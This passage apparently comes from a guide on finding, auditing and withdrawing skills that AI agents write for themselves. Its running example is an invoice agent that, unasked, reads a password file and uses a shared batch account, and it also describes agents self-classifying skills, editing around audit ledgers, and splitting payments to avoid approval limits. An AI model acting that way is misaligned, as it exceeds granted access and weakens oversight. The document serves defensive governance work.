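| The manager said "save that" and never opened the file | Yes | Yes, until she reviews it | No, because nobody has read it | No |
| The manager read the file and deleted step 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, and the skill no longer calls for it |
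| The manager read and approved all four steps without asking IT | Yes | Yes | No, until IT agrees or someone deletes step 3 | No |
| IT agreed to one use, and the manager later approved the skill | Yes | Yes | No, until IT agrees again or someone deletes step 3 | Only on the first evening |
| IT agreed to read-only use after month-end timeouts for six months, and the manager approved the skill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within IT's limits |

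The second row is the most open to dispute. If a manager asks for a skill that only sorts invoices, it is sensible to treat her request as permission to load it, because she plainly expects the agent to use it. But she can't have agreed to a step she doesn't know about, and nobody can tell whether the skill contains one until someone reads the file.

### Would people approve everything without reading it?

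Requiring this much care for every skill could make matters worse. Suppose a company has 200 agents that each save two skills a week. At ten minutes per review, checking them would take about 67 hours a week. Reviewers would soon approve skills without reading them, and the company would have a record of human approvals that involved little judgement.

Research on other kinds of approval supports this concern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the tenth of reviews done with the least experience and the tenth done with the most, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This doesn't prove that reviewers became careless, because better code could explain part of the shift. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* offers more direct evidence. User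 review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed, and in 80 of them the user had allowed actions without any prompt.

People who approve fewer actions may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than others did. They may have been watching the work instead of answering each approval request. Watching is harder with a saved skill, because an agent may load it months later when nobody is watching.

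The usual answer is to ask people less often about minor matters and save their attention for serious ones. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes a "governance gradient" for skills, from fully autonomous to fully under human control. A skill's position depends on its permissions, its past record and how far automatic checks cover it, and the skill can move towards autonomy over time. Zhang and Zhang's argument suggests, however, that a good record may reduce the number of reviews but shouldn't extend what the skill is allowed to do.

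A scheme for self-written skills could sort them by their possible effects:

| Tier | What the skill can affect | Who approves it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the agent's own output, using data the task already needs | A standing policy, with spot checks by the team owner | Group unmatched invoices by supplier |
| 2 | Records or work that belong to the team | The team owner, before the first reuse | Add a comment to each disputed invoice |
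| 3 | Money, credentials, personal data, other teams' systems, or anything sent outside the company or hard to undo | The team owner and the owner of each affected system | Use the batch account, or accept a 2% difference |
| 4 | Permissions, approval settings, logs or monitoring | Nobody through the agent; an administrator makes any such change separately | Turn off review of new skills |

If 300 of the 400 weekly skills fell into the first tier, people would have 100 left to read, which would take about 17 hours. They could then spend more time on step 3 than on a skill that sorts a list.

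Some experimental evidence supports asking for approval selectively. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, agents completed all 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, under the approval designs that tied a person's consent to specific effects, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The approvers were simulated, though, so they didn't tire or hurry as people do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that screening actions by risk was the only approach claimed to offer both high security and low fatigue, and that no product in its review had adopted it.

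The tiered scheme has a weakness, because someone must judge a skill's effects before deciding how carefully to examine them. If the agent makes that judgement, it can put its own skill in the first tier. A quick automatic check may classify the freight rule as a harmless note on matching. Two skills can also be safe separately but harmful together, for example if one copies supplier records to a shared folder and another sends the folder's contents to an outside auditor every Friday.

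*Approve What, Exactly?* shows a similar gap. When the policy had no limit on total spending, an attacker could always succeed by splitting a payment into amounts too small to need approval. The attack never succeeded when the policy limited total spending over a period. A company that uses tiers therefore needs limits on the combined effects of skills as well as on each skill.

It can also assign tiers according to what the agent's access would allow, regardless of what the skill appears to do. This is harder to evade, but it puts every skill of a powerful agent in a high tier and brings back the long queue of approvals. As long as the invoice agent can open `config/batch.env`, even its skill for sorting invoices would belong in tier 3. If IT removed the agent's access to that file, the sorting skill could go back to tier 1.

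## How can an organisation find and list them?

An organisation can find self-written skills by searching every place from which its agents load procedures, working out where each file came from, and comparing the file's content hash with the approved register. Any item whose hash is missing from the register needs review. Periodic searches miss skills that an agent writes and uses between searches, so the organisation also needs alerts. It should test how much its searches miss.

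### Where the files are

Products store skills and workflows in different folders, and many of the folder names start with a dot, which hides them in an ordinary file listing. The table gives the main locations for two agents, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, its workflow documentation, and Nous Research. In the table, `~` means a user's home folder.

| Agent | Location | What is there |
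|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `~/.claude/skills/` | Personal skills, with copies from the user's online account in the subfolder `synced/` |
| Claude Code | `.claude/skills/` in a repository or in any folder below its top level | Project skills |
| Claude Code | `/etc/claude-code/.claude/skills/` on Linux | Skills that administrators deploy to everyone on the machine |
| Claude Code | `.claude/commands/` | An older one-file format, which still works |
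| Claude Code | `.claude/workflows/` in a repository, and `~/.claude/workflows/` | Saved workflows |
| Claude Code | Session folders under `~/.claude/projects/` | The script of every workflow run, saved or not |
| Hermes Agent | `~/.hermes/skills/` | Bundled, downloaded and self-written skills together |
| Hermes Agent | `.hermes/skills/` and `.agents/skills/` at the top of a repository | Project skills |
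| Hermes Agent | `~/.hermes/pending/skills/` | Changes waiting for approval |
| Hermes Agent | `~/.hermes/skills/.archive/` | Archived skills, which a user can restore |

Settings can add to these locations or move them, so an organisation should read each agent's settings before it searches. In Hermes, `skills.create_dir` sets the folder that new skills are redirected to, `skills.external_dirs` lists shared folders, and each user profile has a separate home folder. In Claude Code, the variable `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` moves the personal workflows folder, and a user can add skills from another directory for one session with `--add-dir`. OpenClaw keeps self-written skills in each agent's workspace, so an organisation that uses it needs a list of workspaces.

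Scheduled jobs need their own check because they run unattended. A scheduled job in Hermes can list the skills it uses, and a job whose working folder is in a trusted repository also loads that repository's skills. In Claude Code, a task scheduled on the desktop loads the personal skills on that machine, but one scheduled in the cloud does not.

Claude Code's built-in `/verify` command can save a skill that the user may not expect. When someone runs it to check a code change and Claude has to work out how to build and start the app, Claude writes the method to `.claude/skills/verify/SKILL.md`. At the top level of a repository, this file replaces the built-in command. Since version 2.1.286, Claude Code's default instructions have also told Claude to run a project skill of that name before each commit, unless the commit changes only documentation or tests. Checking one change can therefore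 create a skill that runs before nearly every later commit, and its name makes it look like part of the product.

### Collecting from machines and accounts

On laptops and servers, the search needs administrator rights so that it can open the home folder of every account, including agents' accounts. The invoice agent has its own account, so a search limited to employees' folders would miss "reconcile-invoices".

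Searching the disk is better than asking an agent which skills it has. Claude Code doesn't list a skill in a lower-level folder until Claude has worked on a file there, and Hermes leaves out a skill if another with the same name has displaced it. For each item, the search should record the machine, account, full path, time of last change and a hash of every file. It should also keep a copy of the text, since the agent may rewrite the skill before anyone reviews it. Some skill folders are links to a folder elsewhere, so the search should record the real location to avoid counting one skill several times.

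An organisation needs to search its repositories separately, on the server that hosts them, and include unmerged branches. An agent may have saved a skill in a branch that is not on any laptop at the time of the search.

Other skills belong to online accounts. Borah notes that employees without technical training can add a skill on claude.ai with one click. Claude Code's cloud sessions and Cowork, the agent in Anthropic's desktop app, load the skills enabled for the user's claude.ai account and ignore `~/.claude/skills/`. Claude Code copies account skills to the `synced/` folder when a user signs in from the terminal with that account, but not when someone connects with an API key or through Amazon Bedrock. A company therefore has to collect these skills from the account settings or the supplier's administrator console, or ask the account holders if the console can't list them.

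Asking people is also the best way to find agents that the company doesn't know about. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has long advised on shadow IT, the devices and services that staff use without the IT department's knowledge. Its *Spotlight on shadow IT* explains that staff rarely act out of malice and are usually struggling to do a task with the approved tools. Its *Shadow IT* guidance recommends finding these devices and services, meeting the need behind them and taking a "no-blame approach", because punishing one person makes colleagues reluctant to disclose their own practices.

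The NCSC has since applied this advice to AI, writing in its guidance on shadow AI that "you cannot manage what you do not know" (quoted in ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the agency wants organisations to reduce unapproved use but doesn't expect them to eliminate it, since they can't block every AI tool. The quoted advice concerns tools that staff choose rather than procedures that agents write, but a company that doesn't know about an agent won't know about its skill library either.

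A short questionnaire could ask which agents people use, through which accounts, and whether any of them run on a schedule. In ITPro's *The new shadow IT*, Alex Bakker of the research firm ISG proposes an "AI App Amnesty", in which employees hand over useful tools they have built and IT takes responsibility for maintaining them. The same offer could cover skills. An accounts clerk is more likely to mention an agent that reconciles invoices if they expect support rather than a ban.

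### Where each skill came from

Once the company has a list, it can try to work out who or what wrote each item. The easiest skills to identify are those that came with the product or from a registry. Hermes records the content hash of each bundled skill in `.bundled_manifest`, and the source address and hash of each skill downloaded from a third party in `.hub/lock.json`. If a skill's current hash matches the recorded one, the skill has not changed since Hermes recorded it.

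A mismatch with the manifest shows that the skill has changed but not who changed it. Hermes treats an altered bundled skill as "user-modified" even when its own background review made the edit. A match doesn't prove that the skill is unedited, because the command `hermes skills reset` can keep an edited copy and make it the new baseline. For an important skill, the company should compare the file with the publisher's release.

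Subtracting all the bundled and downloaded skills leaves everything written locally, by people and agents alike. Hermes once treated this remainder as agent-written, and Nous Research warned that hand-written skills looked the same as those the agent had saved.

Hermes now stores a `created_by` field for each skill, but the field does not reliably show who wrote the skill. Nous Research describes it as "a policy flag, not a provenance claim". In its sample status report, the curator manages 43 skills and leaves 112 alone. Of the 112, 34 are older than the field and 78 came from conversations, where the agent may have saved a skill with or without a request. A search for skills marked as created by the agent would therefore find 43 of the 155 and miss any self-written ones among the rest. It could also return skills written by people, because a user who hands a hand-written skill to the curator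 gives it the same mark.

The audit ledger in Hermes is much better evidence. Hermes adds an entry for each change made through the skill tool, the curator or Hermes's own commands. The entry records the kind of actor (agent, curator or user), the action, the hash of each affected file before and after, and, where Hermes can identify it, the session. If the background review added step 3 to the accounts team's own skill, the ledger would show that the curator patched the file that night, because Hermes records the review's changes under the curator's name. The company could recover the earlier text from the stored copies.

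The ledger has gaps, however. An administrator can turn it off, and if Hermes fails to write an entry, the change still goes through. If the ledger stays above 5 MB after compaction, Hermes removes the oldest entries unless someone has set the limit to zero. An agent can also bypass the ledger by editing a skill with an ordinary shell command. A company can detect such edits by comparing each file's current hash with the last one in the ledger, because a difference means something changed the file another way. It should also copy the ledger regularly to a system the agent can't write to, since the original is in the agent's own skill folder.

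Some products record in the skill file itself that an agent created it. The *Skill lifecycle* documentation for PraisonAI, another agent framework, shows a SKILL.md header with the fields `agent-created: true` and a creation date. Unlike a separate log, this mark stays with the file when someone copies it to another machine, but anyone who can edit the file can remove the mark. The header also holds a count of how often agents have used the skill, so if the framework updates that count in place, every use changes the file's hash.

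For a skill in a repository, the version history shows which account committed each change and when. If the agent works through an employee's account, the history shows the employee's name. With detailed telemetry turned on, Claude Code exports the identifier of each commit that Claude makes from the command line, so the company can look for those identifiers in the repository to find commits made by an agent. A match doesn't show who composed the text, because an employee may have dictated it.

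On a laptop or server, security software may have recorded which process wrote the file. A text editor suggests that a person wrote it, while the agent's process points to the agent. If the agent used a shell command, the record may name only the shell, so the investigator also needs to know which process started the shell. Claude Code's process also writes the downloaded copies in `synced/`, which may have come from a colleague.

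For some skills, no evidence will show whether a person or an agent wrote them. The file may be older than any log, or someone may have copied it by hand from another machine. Even many agent edits don't prove that an agent wrote the skill, because, as Nous Research points out, Hermes constantly edits skills that people wrote. When the origin is unclear, the company should record it as unknown and review the skill as carefully as if an agent had written it. It can still compare the file with the register without knowing the author.

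### Comparing with the approved register

The register needs enough detail to identify the exact version that someone approved and the limits they set. An entry for the invoice skill, after the manager had removed step 3, might look like this (the details are invented and the hash is shortened):

```
name:         reconcile-invoices
hash:         sha256:9f2c...
origin:       self-written, from the August reconciliation
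approved by:  accounts manager, 14 September 2026
purpose:      month-end reconciliation
agents:       accounts agent only
location:     finance repository, .claude/skills/
review again: if the ledger or the agent's access changes
```

Whoever is authorised to approve the skill supplies the approval, purpose and limits. A program can fill in the hash, which should cover the whole folder. If it covered only SKILL.md, an agent could rewrite a script in the same folder without changing the hash. One method is to hash each file, list the hashes beside their file names in alphabetical order, and hash that list. The program should leave out temporary files created by running a script, as Hermes does, or the hash will change the first time an agent uses the skill. For a workflow, the program can hash the script file.

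The comparison itself is simple. If an item's hash is in the register, the organisation has approved that exact text. If not, the item is a candidate for review, whatever its name and wherever it came from. Suppose a company finds 500 items:

| Result | Items | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The hash is in the register | 380 | Check that the agent and location match the entry |
| The name is in the register but the content has changed | 45 | Compare the new text with the approved version |
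| Neither the name nor the hash is in the register | 75 | Review the whole item |

The company has 120 items to review, or 24% of those it found. Reviewers may have fewer than 120 texts to read, because several machines can have the same unapproved copy. If the 45 changed items contain only 12 different texts, there are at most 87 to read. Comparing a changed item with the approved version will often show that only a line or two is new.

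A skill whose hash is missing from the register may still be authorised. The accounts manager may have approved a new version last week and forgotten to register it. Even when the hash matches, the agent holding the skill may not be permitted to use it. For example, the payroll agent could have a copy of "reconcile-invoices", which the register permits only the accounts agent to use. The 380 matches therefore still need a location check, which a program can do.

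The company should also look for registered skills that are missing from their expected locations. If the approved invoice skill has disappeared from the finance repository, an agent may have deleted it or merged it into a broader skill that nobody has approved.

### Why matching by name fails

A company that compared only names would pass 425 of the 500 items in the example, including all 45 with changed content. Those 45 still have their approved names, since an agent that adds step 3 to an approved skill has no reason to rename it.

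Names are also unreliable when two skills share one, as when the accounts agent loads its own "reconcile-invoices" instead of the team's approved copy. Which copy an agent loads depends on the product. In Claude Code, a personal skill takes precedence over a project skill of the same name, but a project workflow takes precedence over a personal one. Hermes loads the project's version of a skill over the personal version.

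So for each group of skills with the same name, the company needs to use that product's rules to work out which copy the agent would load, not just confirm that the approved copy exists. A simpler policy is to treat every duplicate name with different content as a candidate.

Two different names can also look identical. In its rules for skills from claude.ai accounts, Anthropic treats names as different if one contains a look-alike letter from another alphabet. A person reading a list would probably take them for the same skill.

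### Detecting new skills as agents write them

Even a daily search can miss a skill that an agent writes, uses and deletes between searches. Claude Code, for example, watches its main skill folders and picks up new or edited skills during the current session, so an agent could use a skill soon after saving it.

To detect an unauthorised skill, an organisation needs to record when something writes to a skill or workflow folder, when an agent loads a skill, and which tool calls the agent makes while following it.

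Security software on the machine can raise an alert when a file changes in one of the known folders. This works for any product and also catches edits made through the shell. The alert should trigger a new hash of the file and a comparison with the register, so that staff are notified only about unapproved content.

Claude Code can export records of skill loading and tool calls through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending such data to a monitoring system. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that a company has to turn this on. Claude Code then sends an event whenever Claude invokes a skill with the dedicated tool or a user runs one as a command. It also attaches the active skill's name to each request it sends to the model, and gives all events that follow from one user prompt the same identifier.

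If the accounts agent ran on Claude Code, a simplified version of its log for the second month might look like this:

```
09:02  skill activated  reconcile-invoices       prompt 7c1e
09:14  tool result      query ledger: timeout    prompt 7c1e
09:15  model request    reconcile-invoices       prompt 7c1e
09:15  tool result      read config/batch.env    prompt 7c1e
```

The shared identifier connects the password file to the skill that the agent loaded 13 minutes earlier, but only indirectly, because the documented fields for a tool result don't include the active skill. An investigator has to identify the skill from the model request just before the tool result, which is harder if the agent used several skills for the same prompt. The link is more direct for a workflow, because Claude Code adds one run identifier to the events of every subagent that the workflow starts, so a company can reconstruct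 the whole run.

By default, tool events leave out file paths, commands and skill names, and Claude Code uses the label "custom" for every workflow that a user or Claude has written. The company can log these details by setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` to 1, but the commands may contain passwords, so it should restrict who can read the log. Claude Code also cuts off long inputs after 512 characters, so the log will show that Claude wrote a skill, but the company will usually have to collect the file to read the full text.

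Administrators can set the telemetry options centrally. Fixing the collection server's address prevents developers from sending the data elsewhere, but they can still turn off the export unless the administrator also fixes the exporter setting. The exporter setting is easy to overlook, and a developer who had turned off the export would then look inactive in the logs.

Hermes keeps its records on the machine where it runs. The products compare as follows:

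| Event | Claude Code | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes a skill | File path or command, with detailed telemetry on | Ledger entry with the hashes before and after, for changes through its skill tool |
| An agent loads a skill | One event each time | A running count and the time of last use |
| A tool call made while following a skill | Linked through the prompt identifier and the model request | Not in the ledger or the usage counts |
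| On by default? | No | Yes |

Anthropic also documents exported tool events for Cowork, including permission decisions. For any other agent, a company can ask the agent to save, load and edit a harmless skill, then check whether each action appears in its logs.

Loading records can be incomplete, as they were for Codex in the SkillMisevo experiments. An agent can also open a SKILL.md file as ordinary text. A loading event is therefore good evidence that an agent used a skill, but the absence of one doesn't prove that it didn't.

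### StepSecurity's inventory

A company can write its own search program or buy one. StepSecurity, a security vendor, describes a product of this kind in *Agent Skills*. The software scans developers' machines for skills belonging to 18 named agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. It checks the agents' own folders, a shared folder at `~/.agents/skills`, repositories, plugins and the older Claude Code commands. It also resolves links so that it counts a skill available to several agents only once.

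For each skill, the inventory lists the machines that have it, the agents that can load it and the number of different versions across the company. It flags skills that contain scripts or run shell commands as they load. For Claude Code, it also lists the number of recorded uses. StepSecurity shows a dash instead of a zero when no record exists. Staff can export the list as a spreadsheet and compare it with the approved register.

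StepSecurity marks a skill as "Local", with the origin "Authored on device", when it can't identify a managed source. Someone may still have downloaded the skill or copied it from a colleague by hand. The label narrows the search for skills that agents wrote themselves, but it doesn't distinguish them from skills that employees wrote.

The documented hashes cover only SKILL.md, so two machines could show the same hash even if the scripts in their skill folders differ. The documentation also doesn't list Claude Code's saved workflows among the locations the tool scans. A company that buys the tool would need to fill both gaps. These details come from the vendor, which gives no figure for the share of skills the tool finds, so a buyer should measure that.

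### Testing the search with marker skills

A company can measure the coverage of its search by planting harmless test skills and counting how many the search finds. Someone outside the search team writes the test skills and keeps a private list of them. Each should have a unique hash and contain only a note that it is a test. In Claude Code, setting `disable-model-invocation: true` in a test skill's header keeps Claude from loading the skill automatically.

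The markers should be as varied as real skills. They should be spread across personal folders, project subfolders, redirected folders, unmerged branches, online accounts and servers. A few should be altered copies of approved skills that keep the approved name, to check that the comparison uses hashes. The search team should then run its usual procedure without knowing where the markers are.

Suppose the search finds 17 of 20 markers, which gives an estimated coverage of 85%. Because 20 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 62% to 97% by the standard exact method for proportions. The search could therefore be missing more than a third of all skills, or very few.

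In the earlier example, 85% coverage would mean that the 500 items found are part of a total of about 588, with about 88 still missing. Across the whole interval, between about 15 and 300 could be missing. These estimates assume that real skills are as easy to find as the markers, which is unlikely if the person who placed the markers used the same list of folders as the search team.

More markers give a more precise answer. If the search found all 20, the lower end of the interval would be 83%. To raise it to 95%, the search would have to find 72 out of 72. A small company may find it more useful to look at which markers the search missed. If all three were on servers, the company can fix the search there and repeat the test.

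The test can't measure coverage of places that the people running it didn't think of. If they don't know that the marketing team uses an agent on a supplier's website, they won't plant a marker there.

### What stays out of view

Even a thorough search will miss some self-written procedures. An employee may run an agent on a personal laptop that the company has no right to scan. If the agent uses a work account, the company can still check its own systems for that account's activity, and it can ask the employee. The NCSC's no-blame advice matters most here, because the company may learn about the procedure only if the employee discloses it.

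A search for skill files can also miss skills written in short-lived containers. A cloud service may create a container for one task and delete it minutes later, along with any skill the agent wrote and followed there. No later task can load the deleted skill, so the remaining danger is a copy that the agent sent elsewhere. To detect such a copy, the organisation has to send records of file writes and network traffic out of the container while it is running.

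A hosted agent's procedures may last for years on a supplier's system. Bakker describes how tools built through a chain of prompts become inaccessible when the employee who built them leaves or the account closes. The company should therefore list an account's saved procedures before closing the account.

Procedures can also exist outside skill files. Anthropic recommends creating a skill when part of CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions for Claude Code, "has grown into a procedure rather than a fact", so some of these files evidently contain procedures. A memory note that the batch account worked can have the same effect as a procedure, and a search for skill folders would miss it. The company can search memory and instruction files for the names of accounts, password files and commands, but a procedure written in plain words may contain none of these.

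## How should one be audited, and how is it withdrawn?

To audit a self-written skill, an auditor compares the file with the trace it came from, lists what the skill lets an agent access, and tests the agent with and without it. The auditor then approves, narrows, quarantines or removes the skill. Removing it involves deleting the file and checking for the same step in copies, memory notes, scheduled jobs and other skills.

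### Reading the skill beside its trace

The auditor should work from a copy of the whole folder, identified by its content hash. For each instruction, the auditor finds the point in the trace where the agent first did the same thing and notes what led to it. In the invoice skill, steps 1, 2 and 4 came from the manager's request, but the agent improvised step 3.

At this stage, the auditor also looks for lost conditions by checking who agreed to each unusual action, for how long, and under what circumstances. The trace won't contain all of this information, so the auditor also has to ask people. Their answers also help determine whether the skill meets the four conditions for promotion.

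If the harness has deleted the trace, the auditor can't tell which steps the agent was told to take and which it improvised. The safest course is to assume that the owner of any account, money or data the agent used hasn't agreed to that step until they confirm that they did.

The auditor should check the skill's description separately. It may leave out an important step, as the invoice skill's does, or be so broad that agents load the skill for tasks it wasn't meant for. The auditor can write ten short requests, five that should load the skill and five that shouldn't, and see which ones load it.

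An auditor could compare skills using the three 1-to-5 scales that Mao and colleagues gave their judge model. On the scale for unsafe content, 1 is a safe procedure, 3 a hedged or conditional unsafe step, 4 an unsafe step presented as routine, and 5 an explicit unsafe rule. They count a skill as unsafe if it scores 3 or higher on this scale. The other two scales rate how far the unsafe step reaches beyond its original task and how legitimate it would look to a reviewer. Step 3 would probably score 4, 3 and 4 on the three scales.

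### What the skill can reach

The auditor next lists the data, accounts and outside services that each step uses, along with whoever is responsible for them.

| Step | Data | Account | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Export open invoices | Invoices | The agent's own | Accounts manager |
| 2. Match invoices | Orders and payments | The agent's own | Accounts manager |
| 3. Reconnect after a timeout | The password file, and anything the batch account can open | Shared batch account | IT |
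| 4. List unmatched invoices | Supplier names and amounts | The agent's own | Accounts manager |

None of the four steps uses an outside service. If a step did, the auditor would record the service's address and what the agent sends to it.

Red Hat, a software company, also recommends that organisations restrict who can change the skill folder, log every access and change, and protect those logs. They should scan for stored passwords and review scripts, taking more care when the task is more important, and repeat the review for each new version. Red Hat's advice mainly addresses attackers and flawed code, so for self-written skills, organisations should also prevent the agent that wrote the skill from changing the approved copy.

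The auditor should also check the "allowed tools" field in the header. Red Hat treats it as a limit on an agent's tools, whereas the format's specification defines it as advance approval, so the auditor should test how the product applies it.

### Running the same task with and without it

To find out how an agent will interpret the skill next month, the auditor needs to test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do no real damage. A file and a trace can't show this. For the invoice skill, the sandbox could contain a mock ledger of invented invoices and a dummy password in `config/batch.env`, and have no internet connection. The mock ledger has to time out halfway through, or the agent will never reach step 3.

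The auditor then gives the agent the same harmless request with and without the skill, starting from identical files each time. Agents vary from run to run, so one pair of runs isn't enough. Suppose the agent uses the batch account in nine of ten runs with the skill and in two of ten without it. The skill makes the behaviour much more common, but the agent sometimes finds the account by itself. Deleting step 3 would therefore fix only part of the problem, so IT would also need to stop the agent from reading the password file.

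Even if the agent does nothing wrong in 30 runs, its true rate of wrongdoing could be nearly 10% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit).

*SELFEVOSKILL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses paired runs, one with the skill loaded and one without, to revise skills automatically. In one example, a skill contains an instruction to push code straight to the main branch of a repository that requires review. The instruction is worth examining if the agent does this only when the skill is loaded, but there is little reason to blame the skill if the agent does it in both runs.

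In their method, a model compares the two runs on four points:

- whether the agent followed the skill's steps
- whether the files it produced meet the task's stated requirements
- whether the skill suits the task's data and formats
- whether loading the skill changed the agent's behaviour for better or worse

A single "hurt" judgement outweighs the others. The system edits the passages that seem responsible and runs the task again. If an edited version gets a "hurt" judgement or breaks a stated requirement, the system restores the last version that passed.

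Gao and colleagues tested this on 89 tasks in eight professional fields, using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. With the revised skills, the agent earned 73.9% of the available reward, compared with about 41% with no skill and 57% with the skills supplied with the benchmark. Each figure takes the better of two attempts, so a typical single attempt would score lower. When the researchers replaced the run without the skill with another run that loaded it, the score fell by 4.6 points. When they stopped after one round of revision, it fell by 9.0 points.

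These scores measure task performance, not safety, and in the invoice example the two conflict. Step 3 lets the agent finish the reconciliation despite the timeout, which it might not do otherwise, so comparing finished work would favour the unauthorised step. The auditor has to add the limit as a separate requirement, such as "connect to the ledger only through the accounts agent's own account", and check the trace to see whether the agent complied.

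### Checking combinations

A skill that passes an audit on its own may still cause harm when used with another. Testing every combination is impractical, since a library of 50 skills contains 1,225 pairs. The auditor already has a list of what each skill reads and writes, so they can limit testing to the pairs in which one skill writes to a place that the other reads.

For example, if step 4 saves its list in the shared folder that another skill sends to an outside auditor, someone has to change where the list goes. The skill's auditor can check longer chains the same way, by starting from sensitive data and following it from folder to folder until it reaches an exit. This method will miss data that an agent carries in its own context from one skill to the next, so the auditor should also load the likely skills together in a few sandbox runs. Li notes that even the closest systems in the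 survey don't fully solve the problem of auditing skills in combination.

### The audit record and the decision

A completed record for the original invoice skill might look like this (the details are invented and the hashes shortened):

```
skill:             reconcile-invoices
version audited:   sha256:41d8...  (whole folder)
origin:            self-written, unrequested, August reconciliation
trace:             complete; step 3 began as an improvisation
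description:       fits steps 1, 2 and 4; omits the batch account
data:              invoices, orders, payments, password file
accounts:          accounts agent; shared batch account
outside services:  none
lost conditions:   IT has no record of agreeing to step 3
paired runs:       batch account used in 9 of 10 with the skill,
                   2 of 10 without it
combinations:      step 4 must not save to the shared folder
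scores:            unsafe content 4, reach 3, legitimate look 4
decision:          NARROW: delete step 3, fix where step 4 saves,
                   repeat the paired runs, then approve
other action:      IT blocks the agent from config/batch.env
audited:           11 September 2026
```

Narrowing suits this skill because most of it is useful. Other facts would lead to other decisions:

| Decision | When it fits | Invoice example |
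|---|---|---|
| Approve | Each owner has agreed and the tests found nothing unexplained | IT has agreed in writing to limited use of the batch account |
| Narrow | The skill is still useful without the problem step | IT never agreed to step 3 |
| Quarantine | Someone can supply a missing fact | The manager remembers calling IT, but the person who answered is on leave |
| Remove | The skill has no permitted use, or no real use | New ledger software already matches invoices |

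Removing a skill often reduces performance less than people expect. Li cites a test of 49 public software-engineering skills in which 39 brought no improvement and three made results worse. Self-written skills may do better because they come from the company's own work, but the paired runs will show whether a particular skill improves results.

Narrowing a skill creates a new version with a new hash, so the auditor should repeat the paired runs before anyone adds that version to the approved register.

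### How far automated scanners help

Scanners can shorten the queue of skills to review, and one of them, SkillSieve, costs about $0.006 per skill. But scanners miss some vulnerable skills and wrongly flag some safe ones. Li reports that another scanner, used on public skills, found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones, and that 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable. Someone who wants to hide a harmful step can also evade scanners.

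A language model acting as a judge has similar limits. When people checked 100 of the skills that Mao and colleagues' judge had scored, they disagreed with it on nine. It had missed 5 of 40 unsafe skills and wrongly flagged 4 of 60 safe ones, according to counts worked out from the published rates.

When unsafe skills are rare, those seemingly small error rates can make most of the judge's warnings false. Suppose agents write 400 skills a week and 20 of them are unsafe. At the same error rates, the judge would catch 17 or 18 of the unsafe skills, miss the other two or three, and wrongly flag about 25 safe ones.

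Checking the context of a flagged skill can rule out many false alarms. Li describes a study of public skills that scanners had flagged. Only 0.52% of them still looked suspicious after the researchers considered the surrounding code repository. A self-written skill may have no such repository, but its trace can provide the context instead.

### SafeEvolve

Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve to check skills both when an agent writes them and when it reuses them. A critic, which is a prompted language model, reads each new skill together with the record of its origin, edits and past results. It looks for six problems:

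- rules that reach too far beyond the original task
- instructions to skip verification
- unauthorised privileges
- irreversible actions
- data sent to untrusted places
- unsafe handling of passwords and keys

The critic gives the skill a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks the unsafe passages. A deleter, also a prompted model, may then cut a marked passage or narrow it to the original task, but it can't add anything. The critic scores the result, and the process runs for at most two rounds. The edited version replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise the original enters the library anyway, with the critic's findings attached.

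When an agent reuses skills, SafeEvolve ranks them by usefulness and risk. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve gives a mark to every skill the agent loaded for that task. It retires a skill after two marks or once the skill's risk score reaches 0.6.

The deleter could remove step 3 from the invoice skill but couldn't replace it with "if the ledger times out, stop and tell the accounts team". The agent would then have no instruction for a timeout and might improvise again. The 2% freight rule would be harder for the critic to catch, because it breaks no access limit and looks like ordinary accounting.

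Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with two update methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill. They compared it with SecureClaw, a plugin that audits an OpenClaw installation and tightens its security by fixed rules, and ClawKeeper, which combines safety skills, plugins and a separate watcher. They also compared it with a control that managed skills only by usefulness. The table shows the results in new sessions, where every request was harmless.

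| Protection | Loaded an unsafe skill | Did harm | Completed the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

With SafeEvolve, agents loaded unsafe skills far less often than with the alternatives, but they completed 12.7 points less of their work than with no protection. With a variant, SafeEvolve-UP, the drop was only 1.3 points. SafeEvolve-UP accepts a repaired skill only if the skill still works on a small set of harmless tasks, and it demotes and quarantines a risky skill before retiring it.

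Each row is based on 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve's lower harm rate amounts to six harmful tasks, compared with SecureClaw's seven. That is no real difference, and SecureClaw's agents completed many more requests. The drop from 32 harmful tasks to six is much more convincing.

The averages also hide a large difference between the update methods:

| Protection | Harmful tasks with AutoSkill (of 75) | Harmful tasks with EvoSkill (of 75) |
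|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 21 |
| Usefulness only | 12 | 0 |
| SecureClaw | 7 | 0 |
| ClawKeeper | 11 | 0 |
| SafeEvolve | 5 | 1 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 6 | 2 |

Almost any management of the skill library was enough to reduce harm with EvoSkill, even by a control that didn't assess safety. But neither the usefulness control nor ClawKeeper reduced harm with AutoSkill. A company shouldn't assume that a tool that works with one agent's learning method will work with another's.

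Mao and colleagues then removed SafeEvolve's main parts one at a time:

| Version | Loaded an unsafe skill (of 150) | Did harm (of 150) | Completed the request (of 150) |
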